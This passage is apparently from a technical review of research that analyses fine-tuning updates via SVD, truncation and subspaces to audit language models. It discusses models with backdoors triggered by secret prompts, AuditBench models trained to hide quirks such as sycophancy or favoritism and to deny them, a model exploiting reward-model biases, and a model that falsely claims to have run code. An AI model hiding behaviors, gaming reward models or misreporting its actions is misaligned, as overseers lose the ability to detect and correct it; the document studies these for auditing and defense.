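Setting k = 0 gives the original matrix, and keeping every component gives the fine-tuned one. No other rank-k update has a smaller total squared difference from ΔW, although an update that is close by this measure may still behave differently.

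The two decompositions can describe the same change very differently. Both descriptions are correct, but only the SVD of ΔW isolates what training added. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and training adds 0.1 to all four entries, ΔW has a single component of strength 0.2, whose input and output directions are both (1, 1)/√2. In the SVD of W itself, the same training raises the singular values from 3 and 1 to about 3.105 and 1.095 and turns the singular vectors by about 2.9 degrees.

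*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found this contrast in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning barely changed the singular vectors of the original weights, but most of the top singular vectors of ΔW matched the new task. After training on flower photographs, for example, these vectors corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers".

Zhong and Raghunathan tried both decompositions on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers using the directions of ΔW, and falsely flagged less than 1% of harmless inputs. Using the directions of the weights themselves does not require the original model. This method detected every triggered answer in some models but did little better than guessing in others.

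### Cutting AuditBench updates to rank one

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 models for testing methods of finding hidden behaviors. Each model has one of 14 behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behavior from synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model showed it, and the other half from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. Further training taught all the models not to confess their behavior.

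Each round produced a LoRA adapter, and Sheshadri and colleagues added the two together. If the first adapter is 3u₁v₁ᵀ, the second is u₂v₂ᵀ, and their directions are perpendicular, then keeping only the strongest component of the sum removes exactly the second adapter. The model would keep its behavior but lose the training against confessing. But if both adapters share the input direction v₁, their sum is (3u₁ + u₂)v₁ᵀ, which already has rank one, so keeping only the strongest component removes nothing.

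*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests whether real adapters resemble the first case by keeping only the strongest component of each matrix's update. In an initial experiment, the truncated models answered 15 general prompts asking about unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten behaviors, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. GPT-5 succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on transcripts. The later workshop paper reports the same pattern.

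Rank-one truncation is a mild change for many of these adapters. Most matrices in the initial experiment had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The strongest component's share of the energy is one divided by the stable rank, so that component held at least half of the energy in these matrices. In Altaf's full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest component held only 4.2% on average, so rank-one truncation would have removed nearly all of the energy. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) also found a broad update with high effective rank in a released medical model. The adapters' low stable rank may therefore come from LoRA or from teaching only one narrow behavior.

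The success rate on document-trained models is high, but a simpler tool does nearly as well. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigator model a tool that has the target model continue many varied pieces of plain text. With this tool, the investigator found the behavior in 83% to 87% of runs on document-trained models, without using the original model or any weights. The comparison is loose because their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, not GPT-5. A fairer baseline would use GPT-5 and the same 15 prompts on the untruncated models.

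The result also doesn't establish that the strongest component encodes the behavior and the weaker ones encode the training against confessing. The second round of training also included examples of the behavior, so the second adapter may reinforce it. Truncation also makes the whole update smaller, which might be enough to make the model more likely to confess. Researchers could test this by shrinking every component by the same factor, or by keeping only the second-strongest one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes a method that amplifies the differences between the two models' next-token scores without changing the weights, and it performed about as well as truncation.

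### Confessing a behavior and having it

The experiment mainly measures whether a model describes its behavior. For example, one model had learned to praise only Anthropic researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, the full model said it sometimes hedged too much, while the truncated model said it might be too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations. The truncated model's answer is close to the truth, but it describes favoritism rather than showing it.

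A model trained on transcripts can have a behavior without being able to describe it. Even before the training against confessing, models trained on transcripts confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for those trained on documents. Truncation can at best undo the training against confessing, so it could not raise the transcript-trained models' confession rate much above 10.5%. Its low success rate on these models therefore doesn't show that their behavior lies outside the strongest component.

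Sheshadri and colleagues measure the behavior and confession separately. They count how many of 50 scenarios designed to elicit the behavior do so, and they use 50 other prompts to test confession. Running the behavior test on truncated models would show directly whether the strongest component is enough to produce the behavior.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, detect behaviors without any confession. They train a random fraction p of a model's adapter parameters on examples of a suspected behavior, and compute

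R = (behavior score after training the fraction p) / (behavior score after training all of them).

A model that already has the behavior should reach a high R with fewer trained parameters. Kane and colleagues used this difference to distinguish seven transcript-trained AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when they trained 10% to 20% of the parameters. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behavior. For a model whose hidden behavior was skepticism of AI regulation, the examples showed an assistant dismissing internal safety checks and urging rapid deployment.

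The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had deliberately hidden. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. Training 5% of the adapter gave an R of 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for lashing out angrily or recommending hard drugs. However, an auditor has to suspect a behavior before writing examples of it. Kane and colleagues also chose the seven AuditBench models partly because they showed their behaviors clearly.

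### An adapter with 52 biases

An update that teaches many things should be harder to summarize with one component. The developers of rank truncation tried the method on a model from earlier research that exploits 52 biases of the reward models that grade answers. One bias favors numbers with a decimal place, so the model might tell someone to do 15.0 push-ups. This model's adapter matrices had much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench.

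The investigator could name at most ten biases. It identified none at rank one, three at rank two and three at rank three. It suggested that reward models were the common cause only at rank three. This is consistent with several behaviors being spread over several components, but the experiment was small and preliminary. With 52 possible biases to match, a few of the ten guesses could also be right by luck. Guesses based on the original model's answers would show how often that happens.

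### Reading components as words

An auditor can also try to read a component without running the truncated model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) converted the strongest output directions of ΔW into ranked lists of words. Their best version uses a matrix that estimates how the later layers carry each direction to the model's output. On backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a word naming the backdoor was among the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

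They knew which words to look for, which an auditor would not. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one case, a matrix's learned input directions pointed to the trigger, but they did so just as strongly in a control model with no backdoor.

The singular directions of ΔW also depend on the order of the hidden units in each MLP, which is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but ΔW then includes the difference between the two units' weights. Shuffling many units adds a large change to ΔW that has no effect on behavior and obscures the trained change. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this kept their weight-based methods from finding the backdoor. Methods that compare activations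 or outputs still worked, but they failed on models trained to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent.

Summaries of the weights can also leave out signs of a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model given a one-page summary of each update flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. It flagged 41 when given a comparison of the models' outputs instead. The adapters changed only attention matrices, while part of the summary covered only the MLP.

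### Shortcuts in the weakest components

Keeping the strongest component exposes an unwanted behavior in AuditBench, but Sun and Troitskii (2026) used the same operation in *Shortcuts in the Tail* to reduce one. They fine-tuned all the weights of three models on classification tasks where a misleading cue often gives the right answer. In a set of online comments, for instance, mentions of identity groups often occur in toxic comments, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

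They measured reliance on the cue as accuracy on examples where it helps minus accuracy on examples where it misleads. The table shows the percentage by which this gap shrank when they kept only the strongest 5% to 20% of the components. Accuracy fell by less than two points in every case.

| Model | Toxic comments | Logical inference | Fact-checking | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
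| Gemma-3-1B | 42 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 45 | 44 | 38 |

These are best-case results, because Sun and Troitskii chose the share of components for each entry that reduced the gap most. They describe the reduction on toxic comments as up to fivefold, but a 68% reduction is only about threefold.

Dropping most of an update brings the model closer to its original state, which could reduce the gap even if the weak components play no special role. Two controls make this less likely to be the whole explanation. When Sun and Troitskii kept the weakest components instead, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank, and randomly chosen components gave results in between. They still allow that a partial return to the original model may explain some of the reduction. LoRA adapters of ranks 16 to 256 relied on the cue about as much as full fine-tuning did, so training at low rank does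 not have the same effect as cutting the rank afterwards.

The strongest components thus carry an unwanted behavior in AuditBench and mostly useful skills in these classifiers. SVD orders components by the size of the change, regardless of whether the change is wanted. The AuditBench adapter mainly adds the hidden behavior, whereas the classifiers mainly learn the task and also pick up the cue, which is a less consistent pattern.

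Another of Sun and Troitskii's experiments supports this reading. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive one, so the marker alone could fit the training data. On balanced test data, the fine-tuned model was right only about 51% of the time. Truncation no longer separated the shortcut from the task. As it removed more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank together, until the model returned to its original accuracy of about 87%.

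An auditor who doesn't know what a model mainly learned from an update therefore can't tell in advance whether truncation will expose a behavior or remove it. The two studies also used different training methods, LoRA for the AuditBench updates and full fine-tuning for the classifier updates.

### Rescaling the components of a trained adapter

A gentler edit keeps every component and changes only its strength. This resembles SVF but rescales the directions of ΔW. *Spectral Surgery* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to finished rank-16 LoRA adapters. It edits two matrices per layer, or 2 × 32 × 16 = 1,024 singular values in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-8B.

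No further training is involved. For each component, they use 128 examples to calculate

gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ,

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW. If gₖ is positive, strengthening the component would raise the loss, so the edit weakens it, and if gₖ is negative the edit strengthens it. They then rescale the singular values of each matrix so that their sum stays the same. The control edit strengthens and weakens components at random.

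| Model | Benchmark | Unedited | Random | Guided by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 66.1 | 61.4 |
| | HumanEval | 48.8 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| | IFEval | 30.5 | 30.6 | 22.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 74.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| | HumanEval | 48.8 | 49.4 | 51.2 |
| | IFEval | 59.0 | 59.7 | 17.3 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

The 4.4-point gain on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, is the clearest success. But the guided edit raised only three of the eight scores, while the random edit raised five, mostly by very little. Tian and colleagues count improvements in seven of the eight cases by taking the best of four editing rules for each case, including the random edit. Their largest coding gain, 2.4 points, means four more problems solved out of 164.

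The failure on IFEval is more relevant to alignment, because IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as format requirements. The guided edit cut Qwen's score from 59.0% to 17.3%, and to 1.7% without the rule that keeps the sum constant. Rescaling 1,152 numbers can therefore destroy much of a model's ability to follow instructions, even though every direction in the adapter stays the same. The random edit didn't cause a similar drop, so the damage came from strengthening and weakening particular components.

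### Scaling versus rotation in post-training

Comparing the SVD of W before and after training lets researchers test which part of a change matters. He and Cao found that post-training scales the main singular values almost uniformly and rotates the singular vectors. They also reversed each change separately. In the first test, they gave each post-trained matrix the original model's singular values, multiplied by a constant, and kept the new singular vectors. The table shows accuracy for two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

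| Model | Singular values | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Its own | 85.1 | 65.5 | 48.0 | 30.4 |
| | Original, rescaled | 85.6 | 61.7 | 49.5 | 26.0 |
| Long reasoning | Its own | 62.9 | 32.7 | 25.0 | 7.0 |
| | Original, rescaled | 69.5 | 41.5 | 35.5 | 9.5 |

Most of the performance remains, and the reasoning model improves. That improvement may be an artifact, because He and Cao cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which penalizes a model that reasons at length.

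They compare the scaling to a change in temperature, a setting that makes a probability distribution sharper or flatter. Attention scores are products of two matrices' outputs, so multiplying both matrices by 1.1 multiplies every score by 1.21. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token's share of the attention rises from 73% to 77%.

Reversing the rotation had a far larger effect. When He and Cao restored the original singular vectors on one side of each attention matrix and left the other side rotated, the models produced nonsense and scored 0% on every benchmark. Applying the matching rotation to the restored side brought the instruction-tuned model back to 84.5% on GSM8K.

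The collapse to 0% is weaker evidence for the importance of rotation than it looks. If several singular values are equal, rotating their input and output directions together doesn't change the matrix. For example, the identity matrix stays the same if its directions turn by 90 degrees on both sides, but undoing the turn on one side gives a matrix that turns every input by 90 degrees. Large language models have many nearly equal singular values, so restoring the original directions on only one side can ruin a matrix even if the joint rotation barely changed it.

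Swapping the singular values is more informative. If a model keeps most of its performance with the original singular values, then most of what it learned in post-training must lie in the singular vectors. SVF can't rotate these, so it can't make the changes that matter most in ordinary post-training, and its gains in math must come from a different solution. The rotation ablation in *AntiPaSTO* suggests that the singular vectors matter for honesty too. He and Cao studied only supervised post-training, and their benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so the same test on refusal or sycophancy could give different results.

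### Penalizing rotation during fine-tuning

If rotation carries what a model learns, it may also cause the model to forget. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* attributes the loss of general ability in supervised fine-tuning mainly to shifts in important singular directions. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to prevent such shifts by adding a penalty to the training loss for each matrix:

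λ‖Uₖᵀ(W′ − W)Vₖ‖².

Here W′ is the matrix during training, and Uₖ and Vₖ hold the top k singular directions of the original W. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared entries. In most experiments k is 768.

The penalty applies to every change within the top 768 directions, including changes to their singular values, so it doesn't isolate rotation as the method's name suggests. It also doesn't penalize changes that link a top direction with one outside the top 768, which can also rotate the top direction. The method still reduced the measured rotation of the top directions in all three models tested.

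The experiments trained every weight on math solutions and then tested math and other abilities. The table shows the average over six math benchmarks, the average over six other benchmarks, and separate results for two of those other six that relate to alignment.

| Model | Training | Math | Other abilities | Safety | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 17.6 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 59.5 |
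| | Ordinary | 25.7 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 56.3 |
| | With penalty | 26.0 | 43.4 | 60.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 36.5 | 54.1 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| | Ordinary | 37.8 | 52.7 | 70.3 | 62.4 |
| | With penalty | 39.2 | 53.4 | 70.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 26.7 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| | Ordinary | 25.7 | 41.1 | 60.0 | 50.6 |
| | With penalty | 26.9 | 42.8 | 60.8 | 52.3 |

The penalty improves both averages for every model, but it protects safety only slightly. Ordinary training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's safety score by 5.9 points, and the penalty recovered less than one point. Only Llama ended up safer than it started. An existing method, which gives less weight to training tokens to which the model assigns low probability, preserved more safety in both Qwen models, with scores of 72.4 and 66.0, but those models learned less math. Most of the safety loss in the Qwen models must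 therefore come from changes that are either outside the top 768 directions or too small for the penalty to stop.

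## Whether a small sufficient change shows where a behavior is stored

A small change that produces or removes a behavior shows only that the change is sufficient to do so. The claim that the behavior is localized, meaning stored in an identifiable part of the model, is stronger. How much more evidence it needs depends on which version of the claim a researcher makes.

### Four claims of increasing strength

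Suppose a researcher finds a small component that affects refusal, such as a direction, a few singular values or a set of neurons. The researcher could make any of these claims about it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Designs that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: changing the component changes the behavior | The behavior changes when nothing else in the model does | Restricted training, steering, rank-one edits |
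| Necessary: the behavior fails without the component | Removing the component stops the behavior without breaking the model | Removing directions, deleting weights or parts of an update |
| Unique: no other component would do | A search that excludes the component finds no substitute | Training in other subspaces, repeating the search after removal |
| Specific: the component serves this behavior alone | Changing the component leaves other behaviors as they were | Tests of related behaviors and unrelated abilities |

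A toy model shows why the weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. Suppose it computes two internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, and refuses whenever their sum is greater than 1. If a harmless prompt sets both to 0, adding 2 to either number makes the model refuse, so each is sufficient. If a harmful prompt gives (0.8, 0.8), setting either number to zero stops the refusal, so each is necessary for that prompt, and neither is unique. If another harmful prompt gives (1.5, 1.5), neither number is necessary. h₁ might also control how formal the answers are, and testing only for refusal wouldn't reveal that.

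Most experiments with restricted training show only that a small change is sufficient to produce a behavior, and that change is often not unique. Training in different random subspaces can improve math scores by about the same amount, and two misalignment directions with a cosine similarity of 0.04 can each make a model misbehave.

A behavior can depend on a set of weights without those being the only weights that affect it. Wei and colleagues found a small set of safety-critical weights in Llama 2, and deleting them weakened refusal. But *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that freezing those weights during later fine-tuning did not keep the model safe, so the fine-tuning must have changed the behavior through other weights.

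Even a single direction can fail to be specific to one behavior. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third one. These results show that a vector's success at one strength is poor evidence of what its direction represents in the model. They don't show that ordinary steering vectors behave this way, because Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to do so.

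### A search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues tested uniqueness and specificity together. They reasoned that a safety subspace of the weights should contain most of any update that affects safety and very little of an update for an unrelated task. They found no such subspace in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, or Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They built their candidate subspaces from finished updates. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned chat model's and used the k strongest output singular directions of the difference as the columns of U. Because general alignment training might be too broad a source, they also fine-tuned base models on safe answers only and built a second set of subspaces from those updates.

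They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay in the subspace:

W′ = W + UUᵀΔW.

If the subspace were specific to safety, this should preserve the harm learned from the second dataset and discard the math learned from the first. The controls were k random directions and k directions chosen at random from the alignment update's own singular directions.

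The table shows how much of fine-tuning's effect remained when k was half its maximum. Math is accuracy on GSM8K, and harm is the average score, from 1 to 5, that a language model gave to answers to harmful requests.

| Model | Math gain kept, alignment directions | Math gain kept, random | Harm kept, alignment directions | Harm kept, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
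| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

In every model, the alignment directions kept more of both effects than random directions did. Both kinds of subspace kept about the same share of the update's energy, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect on behavior, whether the update is useful or harmful.

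They describe the effect as equal for the two kinds of update, but their scores suggest that it is stronger for safety. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions is clearly larger for harm than for math. The math percentages are rough because the gains are small and the scores are rounded (Qwen2.5-7B gained only seven points). Still, the results suggest that the effect is related to safety, though not specific to it.

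In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to remove harmfulness. They fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the alignment subspace. Math accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Deleting the alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as deleting random directions, but it reduced math accuracy faster, so the filter was worse than a random one.

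### What overlap can and cannot show

These experiments leave open the possibility that safety has a subspace somewhere else. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the strongest directions of the updates with each other, using the measure

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers. The result is 1 if one set contains the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

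The updates from alignment training and harmful fine-tuning were never the pair that overlapped most, even though both kinds of training change safety, in opposite directions. Harmful updates usually overlapped more with math updates than with alignment updates. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The results were similar for a model aligned with a different training method.

The math and harmful updates might resemble each other because of how they were trained, regardless of their data. Both came from short fine-tuning runs with the same settings, starting from the same aligned model, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training of the base model. The comparison also covers only the strongest directions, so it could miss a weak one that matters a great deal for refusal.

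Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of math problems and two of harmful text. Activations from math and harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more than activations from the two harmful datasets did. They take this as further evidence that safety is "not linearly separable".

The test doesn't measure separability in the usual sense. Suppose every harmful prompt gives the activation (10, 1) and every harmless one gives (10, −1). Each set spans one direction, and the overlap between them is 0.96, yet the sign of the second number separates the two sets perfectly. High overlap is therefore compatible with the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this. They say that steering can work well within one model, and that they dispute the stronger assumption that there is a stable subspace one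 can edit without affecting anything else.

### The case for separable safety directions

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, make nearly the opposite claim. They look for singular vectors of the original weights that "only contribute to safety" and start safety training from them.

Their method scores each output singular vector uᵢ of a weight matrix. They run the model on harmful requests and find the 128 strongest directions of the matrix's outputs, which form the columns of U_s. Ordinary instructions give U_u in the same way. The score is

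‖U_sᵀuᵢ‖² − ‖U_uᵀuᵢ‖²,

the share of uᵢ that lies in the safety outputs minus the share that lies in the ordinary ones. A vector with shares of 0.8 and 0.7 scores only 0.1, while one with shares of 0.4 and 0.05 scores 0.35 and ranks higher. In each matrix, the 128 vectors with the highest scores become the starting point of a LoRA adapter.

Gu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with existing methods of training against jailbreaks, including ReFAT and CAT, shown below. "Attacks" is the average success rate across direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak. "Usefulness" is the average score across conversation, following instructions, math and answering harmless requests that sound dangerous.

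| Training | Starting point of the adapter | Attacks | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.1 | 82.2 |
| ReFAT | Ordinary LoRA | 12.3 | 80.5 |
| | Safety-critical vectors | 9.7 | 82.2 |
| | Random singular vectors | 10.6 | 80.9 |
| CAT | Ordinary LoRA | 19.1 | 56.6 |
| | Safety-critical vectors | 10.2 | 76.8 |
| | Random singular vectors | 15.8 | 76.4 |

The safety-critical vectors did best on both measures. But with CAT, random singular vectors achieved 98% of the usefulness gain, so nearly all of that gain comes from something other than the choice of vectors, such as the different form of the adapter. With ReFAT, random vectors also achieved about two thirds of the reduction in attacks. The remaining differences are small and may include noise.

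The larger safety advantage with CAT is hard to assess because CAT's attack rates for random vectors and for those with the largest singular values are identical on all seven tests, which suggests a copying error.

The method also doesn't confine training to the chosen vectors. Its adapter has as many trainable parameters as an ordinary LoRA of the same rank, so training can rotate the vectors away from their initial directions. Gu and colleagues show that these vectors are a good starting point for training, but this doesn't establish that safety stays in them.

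The selected vectors are also not unique. When Gu and colleagues added a second dataset of harmful requests to the scoring step, only 60% of the selected vectors remained the same. Training from the new set worked about as well, with an attack rate of 9.9 and usefulness of 81.8. Almost all the positive scores stayed positive, so the method seems to find a large pool of similarly good candidates and rank them somewhat arbitrarily.

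### A dispute mostly about the word "separate"

The two studies agree on more than their titles suggest. Gu and colleagues subtract the second term of their score because safety and usefulness share directions. A vector with a positive score matters more for safety than for ordinary instructions, but it can still matter for both. Ponkshe and colleagues reject the idea of a subspace that serves safety alone, but their results are consistent with some directions mattering more for safety than for usefulness.

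The two studies also differ in that one uses the singular directions of the alignment update, while the other uses those of the original weights. The alignment update includes everything the model learned about being a helpful assistant, so its strongest directions unsurprisingly affect usefulness.

There is still a factual disagreement about whether filtering updates can reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues expect that projecting updates onto a subspace can't do this, but LSSF restored refusal with a filtered safety vector and kept accuracy on the fine-tuned task. Unlike that projection, LSSF adds a safety update and chooses its directions from activations on harmful requests. Running both filters on the same fine-tuned models, with the same tests of usefulness and over-refusal, would show whether that difference explains the results.

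### Side effects between categories of refusal

If behaviors share directions, removing one should disturb others. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*. Their main experiments compare five categories of refusal: harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deception and other policy violations. They found broadly similar patterns in separate jailbreak and sycophancy datasets, but the main figures show side effects among kinds of refusal, not the effect of refusal on sycophancy.

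For each request, they gave the model one prompt telling it to comply and another telling it to follow safety policies strictly. They subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's and used SVD to find the main directions in which these differences varied. They then removed two directions that all the categories shared, which tracked whether the model answered "REFUSE" or "COMPLY". The two strongest remaining directions formed each category's subspace.

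The overlap between two categories is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, the angles between the best-matched directions of the two subspaces. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have squared cosines of 1 and 0, so their overlap is 0.5. The average overlap between categories was 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, 0.33 in Mistral-7B and 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random subspaces.

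Sharma and colleagues tested for side effects by removing one category's subspace from the activations and measuring the change in the log-odds of refusing. A change of 4 in the log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 55.

| Model | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
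| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Removing one category's subspace affected the other categories 91% to 96% as much as its own. But much of this follows from the design, because Sharma and colleagues left the shared "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" directions in the subspaces they removed. Deleting a model's general tendency to refuse will affect every category, whichever one the subspace came from.

The random control is also weak. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.05% of an activation's energy on average, so removing them does almost nothing. A subspace for an unrelated concept, built from prompts in the same format, would be a stronger control.

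Selectivity depended on the number of directions removed. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, removing a single direction changed the target category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. Removing two changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three by 4.2 and 5.1. The third direction increased the side effects without increasing the effect on the target, so a larger subspace is not necessarily a better description of a behavior.

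The side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the deception subspace strongly affected refusals of harmful requests and sexual content, but removing the subspace for either of those had little effect on deception. Overlap between subspaces can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. It also predicted the size of the effects poorly, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B.

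Sharma and colleagues propose that a subspace has wider effects when it lies closer to the directions that determine the decision. Their main results support this for Gemma and Llama. But in one analysis of the larger models, subspaces at larger angles from those directions tended to have wider effects, so the cause of the asymmetry is less well established than the asymmetry itself.

### Singular vectors or neurons

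All these studies describe behaviors with singular vectors, which are mathematically convenient but need not be meaningful to the model.

Neurons are the obvious alternative. In this debate, a neuron is a hidden unit inside an MLP, unlike the input coordinates that O'Brien and colleagues called neurons. The MLP applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, so neurons are a real division within the model's computation. Each neuron then adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. A rank-one adapter on an MLP's last matrix works the same way.

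SVD mixes neurons. Suppose a matrix holds the output vectors of two neurons, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its strongest singular direction weights both neurons equally and outputs along (2, 1). Setting the weaker singular value to zero changes both neurons' outputs to (0.8, 0.4). If the two neurons had separate functions, scaling singular values could not change one function without changing the other.

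Researchers had mostly stopped studying single neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a model with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions.

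Cammarata cautions that the number depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

Other researchers' experiments support the idea more firmly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

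Some evidence favors neurons, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, the principal components of the activations explain the network better than neurons do. Unlike the singular vectors of the network's weights, these components come from SVD of the activations, so they reflect the inputs the network receives.

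A behavior need not be stored in a few neurons, even if neurons are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them had some connection to the fact. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron's function is clear but not specific to either fact.

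The number of active neurons matters too. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

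The choice between the two may matter less for editing than for understanding. IA³, which scales individual activations without using SVD, did nearly as well as SVF on math and coding. A comparison on refusal should also measure side effects, because a basis that matches the model's own divisions ought to cause fewer of them.

### Controls for a localization claim

A study that claims to have found where a behavior sits should include the following controls.

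- Random components show whether any change of that size would work. They should match the chosen component in how much of the activations or the update they contain, as well as in their number of directions.
- Placebo components come from an unrelated concept by the same procedure. They can reveal problems that random ones hide, as the vampire direction did for reward hacking.
- Matched budgets keep one method from winning only because it trains more numbers or makes a larger change. In Llama-3-8B, for example, scaling every neuron in a layer takes 14,336 multipliers, but the matrix that writes the neurons' outputs has only 4,096 singular values.
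- A search for substitutes tests uniqueness. The researcher excludes the component, runs the same search again, and checks whether the next-best candidate works as well.
- Several seeds are necessary for the training, the data sample and the random controls. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of about 4 points. Ten runs each reduce it to about 2.
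- Off-target tests should cover closely related behaviors and harmless requests that look harmful, along with general ability. One broad benchmark is not enough. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept different shares of the math update in Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy ranged from about 50% to 58%, while MMLU stayed between 61% and 62%.

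## What small changes imply for tamper resistance

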